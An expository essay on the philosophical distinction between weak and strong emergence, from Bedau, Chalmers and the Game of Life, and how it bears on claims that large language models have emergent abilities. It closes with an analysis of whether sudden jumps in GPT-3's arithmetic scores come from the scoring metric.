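# Weak and strong emergence, and how to judge claims that language models have emergent abilities

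## What weak and strong emergence mean

Emergence is a relation in which a whole depends on its parts but has features or behaviour that the parts lack. Philosophers have applied the word to tornadoes, ant colonies, living organisms and conscious minds. George Henry Lewes first used it for a philosophical position in 1875, and C. D. Broad gave that position its most developed form in 1925. Broad held that some properties of a whole do not follow, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts taken separately. Quantum chemistry and molecular biology made this look less plausible, and interest faded. It revived in the 1970s, when scientists began to study complex systems on a large scale. Language model researchers use "emergent" in a separate sense, for an ability that large models have and small ones lack.

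Philosophers now usually divide emergence into weak and strong kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that fundamental physical phenomena make up and determine everything else in nature, while strong emergence is not. Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) draws the same distinction and argues that no third form would serve philosophers' purposes. Philosophers agree much less about how to tell which kind a given case is. Two of the best-known accounts, by Mark Bedau and David Chalmers, use the same labels for different tests.

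### Bedau's definition

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) starts from two features of emergent phenomena, which he admits are vague. First, the phenomena depend on underlying processes, in that they consist of those processes and arise from them. Second, they are autonomous from those processes. A tornado, for example, consists of air and water molecules, but it seems to follow its own course, and a person can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics.

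The marks are in tension. If the molecules do everything the tornado does, it is hard to see in what sense the tornado could be independent, but if it does have some independence, something seems to have come from nothing.

Bedau responds by locating the autonomy in how one derives facts about the whole from facts about the parts. He calls the rule that a system's parts follow its microdynamic. By his definition, a macrostate of the system is weakly emergent exactly when one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation".

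A system is anything composed of small-scale parts, whose number and identity may change over time. A microstate is the intrinsic state of a part. A macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of microstates, and the interesting ones usually average over the parts and discard most of the detail. The microdynamic is the rule that determines how the microstates change from one moment to the next. It is usually local, meaning that what a part does depends on what its neighbours just did. External conditions are the inputs that the microdynamic does not supply. In a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. In an open system, external conditions also include whatever flows in and out, and in a system with a random element, they also include the result of each random event.

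To derive a macrostate by simulation, one applies the rule to the starting state, applies it again to the result, and repeats this until it is clear whether P holds. The work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to predict. Most scientific derivations are shorter. For example, the formula for a falling stone gives its height after three seconds without first giving its height after one and two. In Bedau's sense, a macrostate is weakly emergent when no such shortcut exists.

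Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, not which ones people have discovered. In a follow-up, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he imagines a new Newton who finds a short cut for deriving some property. People would then learn that the property had never been weakly emergent. He also imagines a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human, which would reach the answer sooner but would still have to go through every step. So on his account, neither a scientist's surprise nor a shortage of computing power makes a property weakly emergent. Bedau differs from Broad in holding that weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle, since anyone who has the rule and the external conditions can run the simulation and know the outcome for certain.

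### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs in steps on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. The starting pattern and these rules determine everything that happens on the grid.

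Some patterns are easy to work out by hand. In a vertical strip of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to the left and right of the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The strip is now horizontal, and by the same reasoning it becomes vertical again at the next step and keeps alternating forever. This pattern is called a blinker, and patterns that never change are called still lifes.

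The glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The same rule applies everywhere on the grid, so checking those four steps is enough to show that a glider on an otherwise empty grid moves n cells diagonally in 4n steps. We can predict, without running four million steps, that it will then be a million cells away.

The R pentomino also has five cells. In a three-by-three square, it fills the middle and right of the top row, the left and middle of the centre row, and the middle of the bottom row. The first step is as easy to work out as the blinker's. The centre cell has four live neighbours and dies, while the two empty corners on the left have three each and come alive, leaving six live cells. After that, the pattern spreads irregularly, producing gliders and debris. Bedau reports that it settles after 1,103 steps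 into a stable state that just fits a region of 51 by 109 cells. He counts this limit on its growth as weakly emergent because, "as far as anyone knows", the only way to discover it is to run the pattern.

The hedge is needed because, by Bedau's own definition, the limit is weakly emergent only if no short cut exists, and he says he knows of no proof of this. His evidence is that people have studied the pattern and nobody has found a short cut. He also cites Conway's result that Life patterns can form a universal computer. It follows that no general procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise, but there could still be a short argument for this particular one. In the follow-up, Bedau drops the hedge and writes that running the game is the only way to answer the question, which is less defensible than his 1997 wording.

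The follow-up adds a useful contrast. Under a rule Bedau calls All Life, every cell is alive at the next step regardless of its neighbours. Under Spreading Life, any dead cell that touches a live one comes alive, and live cells never die. Both systems have parts, a local rule and large-scale patterns, but neither has weak emergence, because anyone can say at once what the grid will look like at any later time.

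In a richer example, a model by Norman Packard, simple agents search a grid for resources, reproduce and mutate. Bedau describes a version in which each agent also carries a gene for its own mutation rate. Over many runs, selection tended to drive these rates down to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, near the boundary between a frozen gene pool and a disordered one. When the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333 of one run, mutation rates rose sharply and later fell back. No rule in the program sets the mutation rate for the population as a whole. Bedau counts the pattern as weakly emergent, and his evidence, as before, is that simulation is the only known way to find it.

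### Bedau's case against strong emergence

Bedau's notion of strong emergence comes from a definition that Timothy O'Connor published in 1994. O'Connor defines an emergent property of an object as one that depends on the properties of the object's parts but belongs to none of the parts, is distinct from any structural arrangement of them, and directly influences what they do. This influence of a whole on its parts is called downward causation. In its harmless form, the whole acts only through interactions between its parts, as when a traffic jam stops a car by way of the car in front. O'Connor's definition requires a form that does not reduce to anything the parts do to one another.

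Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", since by definition the new power cannot come from the combined powers of the parts. He also thinks the idea is useless, because its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, then about twenty-five years old, and he saw no active research behind them. In the follow-up he adds the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that if the parts are enough to cause what happens next, there is nothing left for a separate power of the whole to cause.

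The charge of magic is the weaker of these complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brian McLaughlin's reply that the basic equations of physics take forces as inputs, and that a force appearing only in certain complex arrangements would be no stranger in principle than the familiar ones. But McLaughlin finds "not a scintilla of evidence" that any such force exists. The case against strong emergence in this sense therefore rests mostly on a lack of evidence, and Bedau accepts that good enough evidence would overturn it.

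### Chalmers's definitions and the case of consciousness

Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*, warns that the word "emergence" covers at least two quite different concepts. As quoted by Ellis (2020) in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, he calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". It is weakly emergent when it arises from the domain and truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". An earlier workshop draft, *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002), doesn't require the phenomenon to arise from the domain. That condition is needed because otherwise the population of Paris would be strongly emergent from the rules of chess, since it can't be deduced from them.

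Gliders are weakly emergent because someone who knows only the birth-death rule would probably not expect stable shapes that travel across the grid. They are not strongly emergent, since their formation can be derived from the rule and the starting pattern with a fair amount of calculation.

Chalmers thinks there is "exactly one clear case" of strong emergence, which is consciousness. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it is like to be that system. He supports this claim with two thought experiments. In the first, a colour-blind scientist knows every physical fact about brains but still could not deduce what it is like to see red. The second supposes a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious, and this seems coherent. If both judgements are right, the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience.

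Chalmers thinks it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state would duplicate the person's experience. But this would follow from the laws of nature rather than from logic alone, so in a world with different laws the same brain might come with no experience. Since the laws of physics do not cover experience, he argues that there must be further basic laws connecting physical states with conscious ones, which he calls fundamental psychophysical laws. These would supplement the laws of physics, and no future physics of particles and fields would make them redundant.

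How persuasive this is depends on the thought experiments. Both rely on what a thinker can deduce or coherently imagine to draw conclusions about what the physical facts entail, and Chalmers states the conclusion conditionally. Anyone who adds that experience has no effects on the physical world faces a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person's experiences would then seem to play no part in explaining why that person believes in them.

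Chalmers expects deduction to succeed for everything else, so that an ideal reasoner with all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could work out the chemistry, biology and economics of the world. Ellis, a mathematician, accepts Chalmers's definitions but disputes this. The electrical properties of a semiconductor depend on phonons, vibrations of the crystal lattice that behave like particles, and physicists who derive those properties have to put facts about the lattice into the calculation. Ellis also quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who says that nobody has come close to deriving Ohm's law from microscopic principles without assumptions suggested by the answer. Ellis considers it a sign of strong emergence when a derivation needs concepts from the higher level.

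In his draft, Chalmers answers this sort of example by arguing that even if the laws of chemistry do not follow from the laws of physics, the facts about molecules plausibly follow from a complete record of where every atom is. The same goes for a crystal, whose lattice is an arrangement of atoms. Ellis's cases are evidence against deducing high-level phenomena from low-level laws alone, but much weaker evidence against deducing them from all the low-level facts, which is the test in the definition Ellis adopts.

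### Where Bedau and Chalmers part

Chalmers and Bedau define weak emergence differently, although Chalmers's draft cites Bedau's 1997 paper as a good discussion of it. A lone glider's path is weakly emergent for Chalmers because it is hard to foresee from the rule, but not for Bedau, because checking a few steps is enough to predict the rest of the path.

An outcome can also be weakly emergent by Bedau's definition but not by Chalmers's. In a variant that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, and every starting pattern soon shrinks to at most a few still lifes and blinkers. An experienced observer is no longer surprised by this. But finding out which still lifes and blinkers will be left, and where, still requires a simulation, so for Bedau the exact outcome remains weakly emergent. Chalmers accepts that emergence in his sense varies with the observer's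 expectations. In a 1990 note that he attached to the draft, he calls emergence "a psychological property" and lists neural networks among his examples.

Bedau and Chalmers differ more on strong emergence. Bedau's definition requires irreducible downward causation, while Chalmers's requires only that the phenomenon can't be deduced from facts about the parts. Chalmers treats downward causation as a separate, open question and considers some interpretations of quantum mechanics the most likely place to find it. Conscious experience that had no effects would be strongly emergent for Chalmers but not under O'Connor's definition. Bedau's weak and strong emergence exclude each other, because weak emergence requires that a derivation from the parts exists and strong emergence requires that the whole has powers no such derivation could explain. For Chalmers, a strongly emergent phenomenon will probably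 be weakly emergent too, because few people will expect something that can't be deduced.

### Objections to the simulation test

Bedau's definition is only as clear as the difference between simulating a system and reasoning about it in some other way. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, cites a 2010 paper by Baker that takes simulation to mean applying the update rule one time step after another. This is the natural reading, but it fits the R pentomino awkwardly. Running the game shows what the grid looks like at step 1,103, but it can't show that growth has stopped for good, because no finite run reaches every later step. To establish that, one has to argue that still lifes never change and blinkers only alternate, so the full derivation combines simulation with short-cut reasoning.

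A defender can answer that simulation is still necessary, because the short cut becomes available only once the simulation has reached the stable state. That seems right, but it changes the test from "by simulation alone" to "not without simulation". It also raises the question of how much simulation is enough, since even the glider needs four steps.

The choice of parts causes a similar problem. The parts may be investors in a model of a market and neurons in a model of an investor. If any division is allowed, someone could divide a simple system into two halves, apply a formula to each, and call the result a simulation. The requirement to go step by step through time rules this out, because a formula gives the answer without the intermediate steps. But the requirement doesn't specify how long a step should be in a natural system that changes continuously.

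Hovda's 2008 repair replaces the sharp line with degrees of emergence, so that the more simulation it takes to derive a fact, the more emergent the fact is. Bedau had already allowed for a spectrum. Hovda's version handles the glider and the R pentomino well, because it places them far apart on one scale. But the amount of simulation needed may depend on the system of proof, because a richer system can sometimes prove in a few lines what takes many steps in a poorer one.

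Berenstain worries instead that the test lets in too much. A grid that looks like static counts as weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation, even though it contains no pattern to explain. Paul Humphreys had described such cases, including one in which every state from first to last is random. Bedau had answered a milder version of the objection by saying that weak emergence is common and often uninteresting, and that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify. Berenstain adds the condition that the macrostate must also be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list.

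Her illustration is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. She says that listing only the black cells takes 29 bits. That figure is too low, because picking out one cell among 144 takes about seven bits, so the list would take about 200 bits, more than the 144 bits of the plain grid. The grid can still be compressed, because a code that assigns a number to each possible arrangement of 28 black cells takes only about 100 bits.

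A deeper problem comes from the measure she adopts, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. If a simple starting pattern evolves into static, a short program containing the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps can produce that static. The condition therefore excludes static that was random from the start, as in Humphreys's case, but includes static that developed from an ordered pattern, which Humphreys had also raised as a difficulty.

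Berenstain also defends the account against Jessica Wilson, who had earlier objected that underivability concerns what people can know, not what exists. Berenstain answers that some limits on derivation hold for every possible reasoner, just as Cantor's proof shows that no mathematician, however clever, could pair the whole numbers one-to-one with the real numbers. The comparison supports Bedau's claim that his test is objective, but it gives less support to the idea that a weakly emergent pattern is anything over and above its parts, which was Wilson's main concern.

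Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, accepts the test but argues that the lack of a short cut rules out prediction only at the highest standards of accuracy and precision. A rougher prediction may still be possible without running every step, much as Bedau could say how often random Life grids produce gliders without knowing what any particular grid would do.

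## Finding which kind of emergence a claim asserts

A person who calls a language model's ability emergent may mean that nobody could deduce it from the model's parts, that running the model is the only way to find out about it, that it came as a surprise, or that smaller models lack it. Each claim needs different evidence. Writers on emergence often cite the example of three-digit addition, which the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, did fairly well and smaller versions could hardly do at all.

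### The two levels

Emergence relates a high level to a low one, so the first step is to identify both. The levels are less obvious for a language model than for the Game of Life, because a claim about GPT-3's addition could be about either of two systems.

One is the trained network answering a prompt. Its low level consists of the weights (billions of numbers set during training), the prompt, the simple arithmetic that each unit performs, and the sampling seed. The seed is included because a model usually picks its next token, a word or piece of a word, at random from the likely ones. The high level is the output text, or some fact about it, such as whether a sum is right.

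The other is the training run that produced the network. Its low level consists of the training data, the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of text, and the seed that sets the starting weights and the data order. The high-level fact is that the finished network can add.

The seed can determine the outcome. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when a model acquires a capability during training depends heavily on its starting weights, although larger models acquire capabilities more often and earlier. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing new random values for all the weights. An ability that depends on this kind of randomness can still be derivable in Bedau's sense, because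 the derivation may use external conditions, including chance events.

The training process and the trained network are easy to confuse. Even if nobody can predict before training whether a network will learn to add, anyone who has the trained weights can quickly compute its answer to 123 + 456.

### Four questions

Once the levels are fixed, four questions sort the claim.

1. Can anyone compute the behaviour from the low level, however long it takes? To deny this is to claim strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.
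2. If so, is running the system the only way to derive it? That is weak emergence in Bedau's sense.
3. Did the behaviour surprise anyone, and whom? Weak emergence in Chalmers's sense depends on an observer's expectations, so the claim is incomplete until it names the observer.
4. Is the ability absent in small models and present in large ones? Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made this sense popular with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

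The second question arises only if the answer to the first is yes, because Bedau's definition requires that a derivation exists. The third and fourth questions are independent of each other. An engineer may expect a larger model to gain an ability that a smaller one lacks, and an ability that improves smoothly may surprise someone who has not followed its progress.

| Sense | What it asserts about GPT-3's addition | What would refute it |
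|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence (Chalmers) | Nobody could deduce the answers from the weights, the prompt and the seed, even in principle | A computation that produces the answers from these |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | A derivation exists, but every derivation runs the system step by step | A shorter derivation |
| Weak emergence (Chalmers) | Certain people who knew the network's basic principles did not expect it to add | A record showing that those people did expect it |
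| Emergent ability (Wei and colleagues) | Small models cannot add, large ones can, and extrapolating from the small ones would have missed this | A small model of the same family that can add, or a trend among small models that points to the large model's score |

### Why model behaviour is not strongly emergent

When GPT-3 answers a sum, a computer derives the answer from the weights, the prompt and the random seed by multiplying and adding. The derivation is long, but its existence rules out strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. The weights can be derived too, since repeating every training update on the same data, with the same seed and rounding, would produce the same weights.

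Chalmers (1990) reached the same conclusion in *Thoughts on emergence*, a note he later attached to his draft. His examples were neural networks (then called "connectionist" networks), the Game of Life, evolution, and an operating system that happens to overload at around 35 users. He wrote that the emergent properties in all of these can be deduced from the low-level ones, perhaps with great difficulty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, agrees. In a footnote to its explainer on emergent abilities, it sets strong emergence aside, saying that definitions implying impossibility "certainly do not apply to deep learning".

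Strong emergence in the sense that Bedau took from O'Connor doesn't fit language models any better. It would require the network as a whole to make its units do something other than what their inputs and weights determine. The output would then differ from the result of the arithmetic, which would lead an engineer to suspect a faulty chip.

Some researchers think strong emergence is compatible with computation. *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem* (Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes, 2025) starts from the fact that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It cites a recent result that makes it possible to verify answers to this problem even where there is no plausible way to derive them from the bottom up. The argument does not apply to GPT-3's addition, because a model that writes an answer of limited length always stops,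 and anyone can compute each token along the way. It would be more relevant to what a program with unlimited memory would do if it ran forever.

A claim of strong emergence would therefore have to be about something that the output does not settle. Someone who worked out every number in a network over a whole conversation would know every word it produced, including any words about feelings. If Chalmers's argument about consciousness is right, they still could not deduce whether the system was conscious. So the claim that a model is conscious could be a claim of strong emergence, but the claim that it can add or translate could not. If "understanding" means answering well across many situations, it can be computed from the network's numbers, but if it means a felt grasp of meaning, the claim is about consciousness.

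### Whether a shortcut exists

It is harder to say whether a model's abilities are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. His test concerns derivations from the low level. Adding two numbers oneself predicts the network's answer whenever the network adds correctly, but this apparent shortcut is not such a derivation, because we learn that the network adds correctly by watching it. Bedau describes laws that people discover by running many simulations and counting the results, and he does not think such laws make the underlying behaviour any less emergent.

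A real shortcut would start from the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe research that looks for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers have found circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects, for example. If someone found an addition circuit and proved from its structure that it carries digits correctly, they could derive the answers without running the network.

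Nobody has shown that such a derivation is impossible for the abilities people call emergent. As with the R pentomino, the case for weak emergence has to rest on the failure to find a shortcut. Bedau notes that even where a proof exists, humans may be unable to find it.

There is some support for weak emergence in training runs. Millière and Buckner note that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training it, even though developers know the data and wrote the update rule. The support is weaker for trained networks, because researchers who look for shorter explanations sometimes find them. Many abilities are plausibly weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but this is unproven, and the answer may differ between abilities.

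### Emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues defined them

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They adapted the idea from a blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and traced it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They summarise emergence as quantitative changes in a system causing qualitative changes in its behaviour.

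Anderson's own concern was narrower. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that he was interested in how the symmetries of basic physical laws become uninformative at larger scales, so that physicists need new variables and new rules. This does not require a sudden jump.

Wei and colleagues listed more than twenty abilities and the scale at which each appeared. They measured scale by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Three-digit addition and subtraction appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. In LaMDA, a Google model, scores on a similar arithmetic test did not rise until the model had 68 billion parameters.

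Another entry is chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps. The emergent property is the usefulness of this technique, which began to help LaMDA on mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters.

The third case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes. PaLM, another Google model, succeeded at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

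It is also unusually clear who was surprised by the Word in Context result. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its architecture or training objective might explain its failure on the task, and they proposed trying a different design. PaLM then succeeded without those major changes, mainly by being larger.

In the addition case, "appeared" may mean only a small improvement. According to survey figures quoted by Krakauer and colleagues, accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues say the ability emerged at 13 billion, where the model still got more than nine sums in ten wrong.

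The scale at which an ability emerges can also change, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better data or a better architecture. Writing out its working helped even a model with 40 million parameters somewhat on eight-digit addition, once it had been trained to do so. Whether an ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense therefore depends on a family of models and how their developers trained and tested them, and "GPT-3's addition is emergent" is shorthand for a comparison between several networks.

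CSET points out that the one-sentence definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability. Taken literally, it would make basketball an emergent ability of professional players, because they couldn't play at age five. Wei and colleagues clearly meant more than this, since they describe scores that stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. Later authors often include suddenness in the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does so, and then reports the objection that the jumps may be a mirage created by the choice of metric.

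### Emergence as a compressed description

To call something emergent, Krakauer and colleagues require a description with far fewer variables that still predicts what the system does. Fluid dynamics is their model case, because it predicts how water flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking any molecule. They do not think a jump makes something emergent. For example, they would not call it emergence if a program started working all at once when a programmer added the last missing piece.

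In a language model, the network itself would have to develop such variables internally, and they would have to explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to hold:

- a new internal organisation that comes with scale
- an abrupt change like a phase transition
- compressed representations that the model actually uses
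- new basic elements for encoding regularities
- the use of what it learned on one task to solve others

A good score on a test establishes none of the internal changes, so someone has to look inside the network.

Krakauer and colleagues' discussion of OthelloGPT shows how demanding their standard is. Researchers trained a network only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The case falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition because it involved no increase in scale, but it comes closer to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' standard than a jump in addition scores does. They still hesitate, because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict legal moves.

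Their account does not treat training consistently. They say that a property "programmed" into a network by extensive training hardly deserves to be called emergent, but their own examples of emergence include features of the visual system that evolution or learning produced. If those features count, training alone cannot disqualify an ability, and whether the ability is emergent depends on whether the compressed description exists.

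This requirement conflicts with Bedau's. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) explains weak emergence as "explanatory incompressibility", meaning that no explanation is much shorter than following the causes step by step. Suppose GPT-3 adds by a compact procedure, such as adding digits and carrying. That procedure is a compressed description that predicts its answers, which favours calling the ability emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' standard. But anyone who derived the procedure from the weights could work out the answers without tracing the model's computation step by step, so the ability would not be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

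In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found cellular automata (the Game of Life is one such system) that have no shortcut at the level of individual cells but are predictable at a coarser level. The two accounts can therefore both apply to one network, as long as they concern different facts about it. For example, predicting the exact probability of every token might require a full run of the network even if predicting the digits of the sum does not.

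### Havlík's emergence in kind

Havlík also rejects defining emergence by scale. He argues that if engineers had built only large models, nobody could say which abilities small models lack, but the large models' abilities would still exist and have the same causes. He says emergence comes from many simple units interacting to produce an ability that none of them has. He calls the levels of neurons and abilities "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that no analytical method leads from the behaviour of every neuron to the network's abilities, or from the abilities back to the neurons.

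Havlík's argument supports weak emergence in Bedau's sense, although his claim sounds like strong emergence. At one point he does say that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce a network's ability to generalise from a description of each neuron's activity. But he also grants that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic and gives the same output for the same input, so its behaviour is computable, which answers the first of the four questions. He also tentatively suggests that Bedau's phrase about underivability without simulation fits neural networks. "No analytical method" has to mean no short derivation, because running the network provides a long one.

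His other points do not strengthen the position. He is right that no single neuron can add, but Chalmers had set aside the idea that emergence is just a whole having a property its parts lack. He did so in 1990 because the idea covers far too much, including filing cabinets and decks of cards. It is also true that nobody can work back from an ability to the neurons, but that is because many different networks can add, just as many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature.

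Havlík also appeals to physics, where philosophers dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of molecules. The comparison is no better as support, because physicists never have a complete record of the molecules in a gas, whereas engineers have every weight in the network.

### From "was not predicted" to "cannot be reduced"

Much of the confusion about emergent abilities comes from an argument that people seldom write out in full:

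1. Nobody predicted from smaller models that the ability would appear.
2. So nobody could have predicted it.
3. So nobody can reduce it to the network's parts and the rules they follow.

The first premise is sometimes true, as it seems to have been for Word in Context. The second does not follow, because other methods may succeed where one fails. In their abstract, Wei and colleagues claim only that people cannot predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating" from smaller models. Someone with a finer measure of progress, or better knowledge of the training data, might have done better. Millière and Buckner observe that people can often trace an ability to the data afterwards. A model's plausible chess moves are less mysterious once we know it trained on thousands of chess games.

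The third statement would not follow even if the second were true. A prediction can use only what people know before training, but a reduction can use everything, including the finished weights. If training GPT-3 were the only way to find out whether it would be able to add, that ability would be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, which by his definition means it can be derived from the low level.

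The gap is easy to miss because "reduce" has several meanings. It may mean that a single neuron has the ability, which is false but uninteresting. It may mean that a short derivation of the ability exists, which is an open question for most abilities. Or it may mean that some derivation exists, however long, which is always true of a model's behaviour.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) comes close to this slide. It observes that people can explain every component of a language model but not the assembled behaviour, and argues that the valuable capabilities are those that "cannot be fully captured by human-readable discrete rules". In support, it says that forty years ago expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, achieved what such rules can capture, and that this proved insufficient. That is evidence about the rules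 engineers managed to write, which may be only a small part of the rules people could read and understand. Even if the thesis is correct, it applies only to "human-readable" rules, and the weights and arithmetic still capture the model's behaviour completely, in a form nobody can read.

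## Testing whether a sudden jump comes from the model or from the score

A graph of test scores against model size depends on both the models' answers and the metric, the rule that turns answers into scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps came from the metric. According to the paper, the models improved gradually, but the researchers who reported the jumps chose metrics that hid the improvement until it was nearly complete.

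### How steady progress can look like a jump

The argument starts from loss, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, roughly following a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues write this as

loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. They use the formula only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Since the loss is −log p, the probability p of getting a token right is exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs smoothly towards 1.

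Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long. Exact match gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Leaving aside insertions and deletions, it averages L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give:

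| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

On a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0 to 0.5 adds about 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 30 more. When answers are longer, the rise also appears at larger model sizes. Under the power law, a model needs L^(1/|α|) times as many parameters to reach a given exact-match score on L tokens as on one token. If α were −0.5, a five-token answer would need a model 25 times as large. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives a factor of the same form.

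### GPT-3's addition scores

Krakauer and colleagues quote survey scores for three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The eighty-fold rise in the score then corresponds to roughly a four-fold rise in accuracy per digit.

This makes the jump much less dramatic but doesn't remove it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives scores for eight model sizes. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 0.15%, and the one with 6.7 billion scored 0.90%. The implied accuracy per digit is 0.11 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so making the model more than fifty times larger raised it by only about 0.1. Slightly less than doubling the size again, to 13 billion, raised it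 by more than 0.2. The implied loss per digit fell by about 28% over the first increase in size and by almost half over the second. Under a single power law, it would fall by the same percentage with every doubling, so if the digits were independent, the exponent L could not explain the whole pattern.

The lowest scores are too imprecise to support strong conclusions, though. There were 2,000 test problems, so a score of 0.15% means three correct answers, and a program that always answered 999 would get two right on average.

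The digits are not independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3's developers noticed that it often failed to carry a 1. A model that never carries would answer 123 + 456 correctly but get only the last digit of 556 + 497 right. It would score about 17%, because only about one in six problems of this kind needs no carrying. A slightly larger model that learned to carry would score 100%. That jump would reflect a real change in how the model adds, and token edit distance would also improve abruptly.

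The right value of L is also unclear. About half of the sums have four digits rather than three, and with L = 4 the implied accuracies become 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. A digit is also not always one token. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that models with a fixed vocabulary split large numbers in unpredictable ways. If a model produced a whole sum as one token, L would be 1 and exact match would equal the accuracy per token, so the exponent could not create a jump.

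In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues derive p^L using an approximation they acknowledge is crude, which replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average. They also assume that the error rate is the same for every token, which they say is false in practice. The derivation shows that exact match can create a jump, but only tests on real models can show whether it did so in a particular case.

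### Small tests hide small abilities

Small tests make the jump in exact match look sharper still. At p = 0.25, a model gets a five-token answer entirely right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about 91% of the time and will appear on a graph to have no ability. The tester would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer.

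Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. It affects exact match more than edit distance, because exact match turns a moderate error rate into a very small success rate. Wei and colleagues' definition requires that small models lack the ability, and a zero on a short test is therefore only weak evidence that they do.

### Rescoring GPT-3

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, the exact-match score rose sharply at the largest size. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. Only the scoring changed, so the metric must account for the difference.

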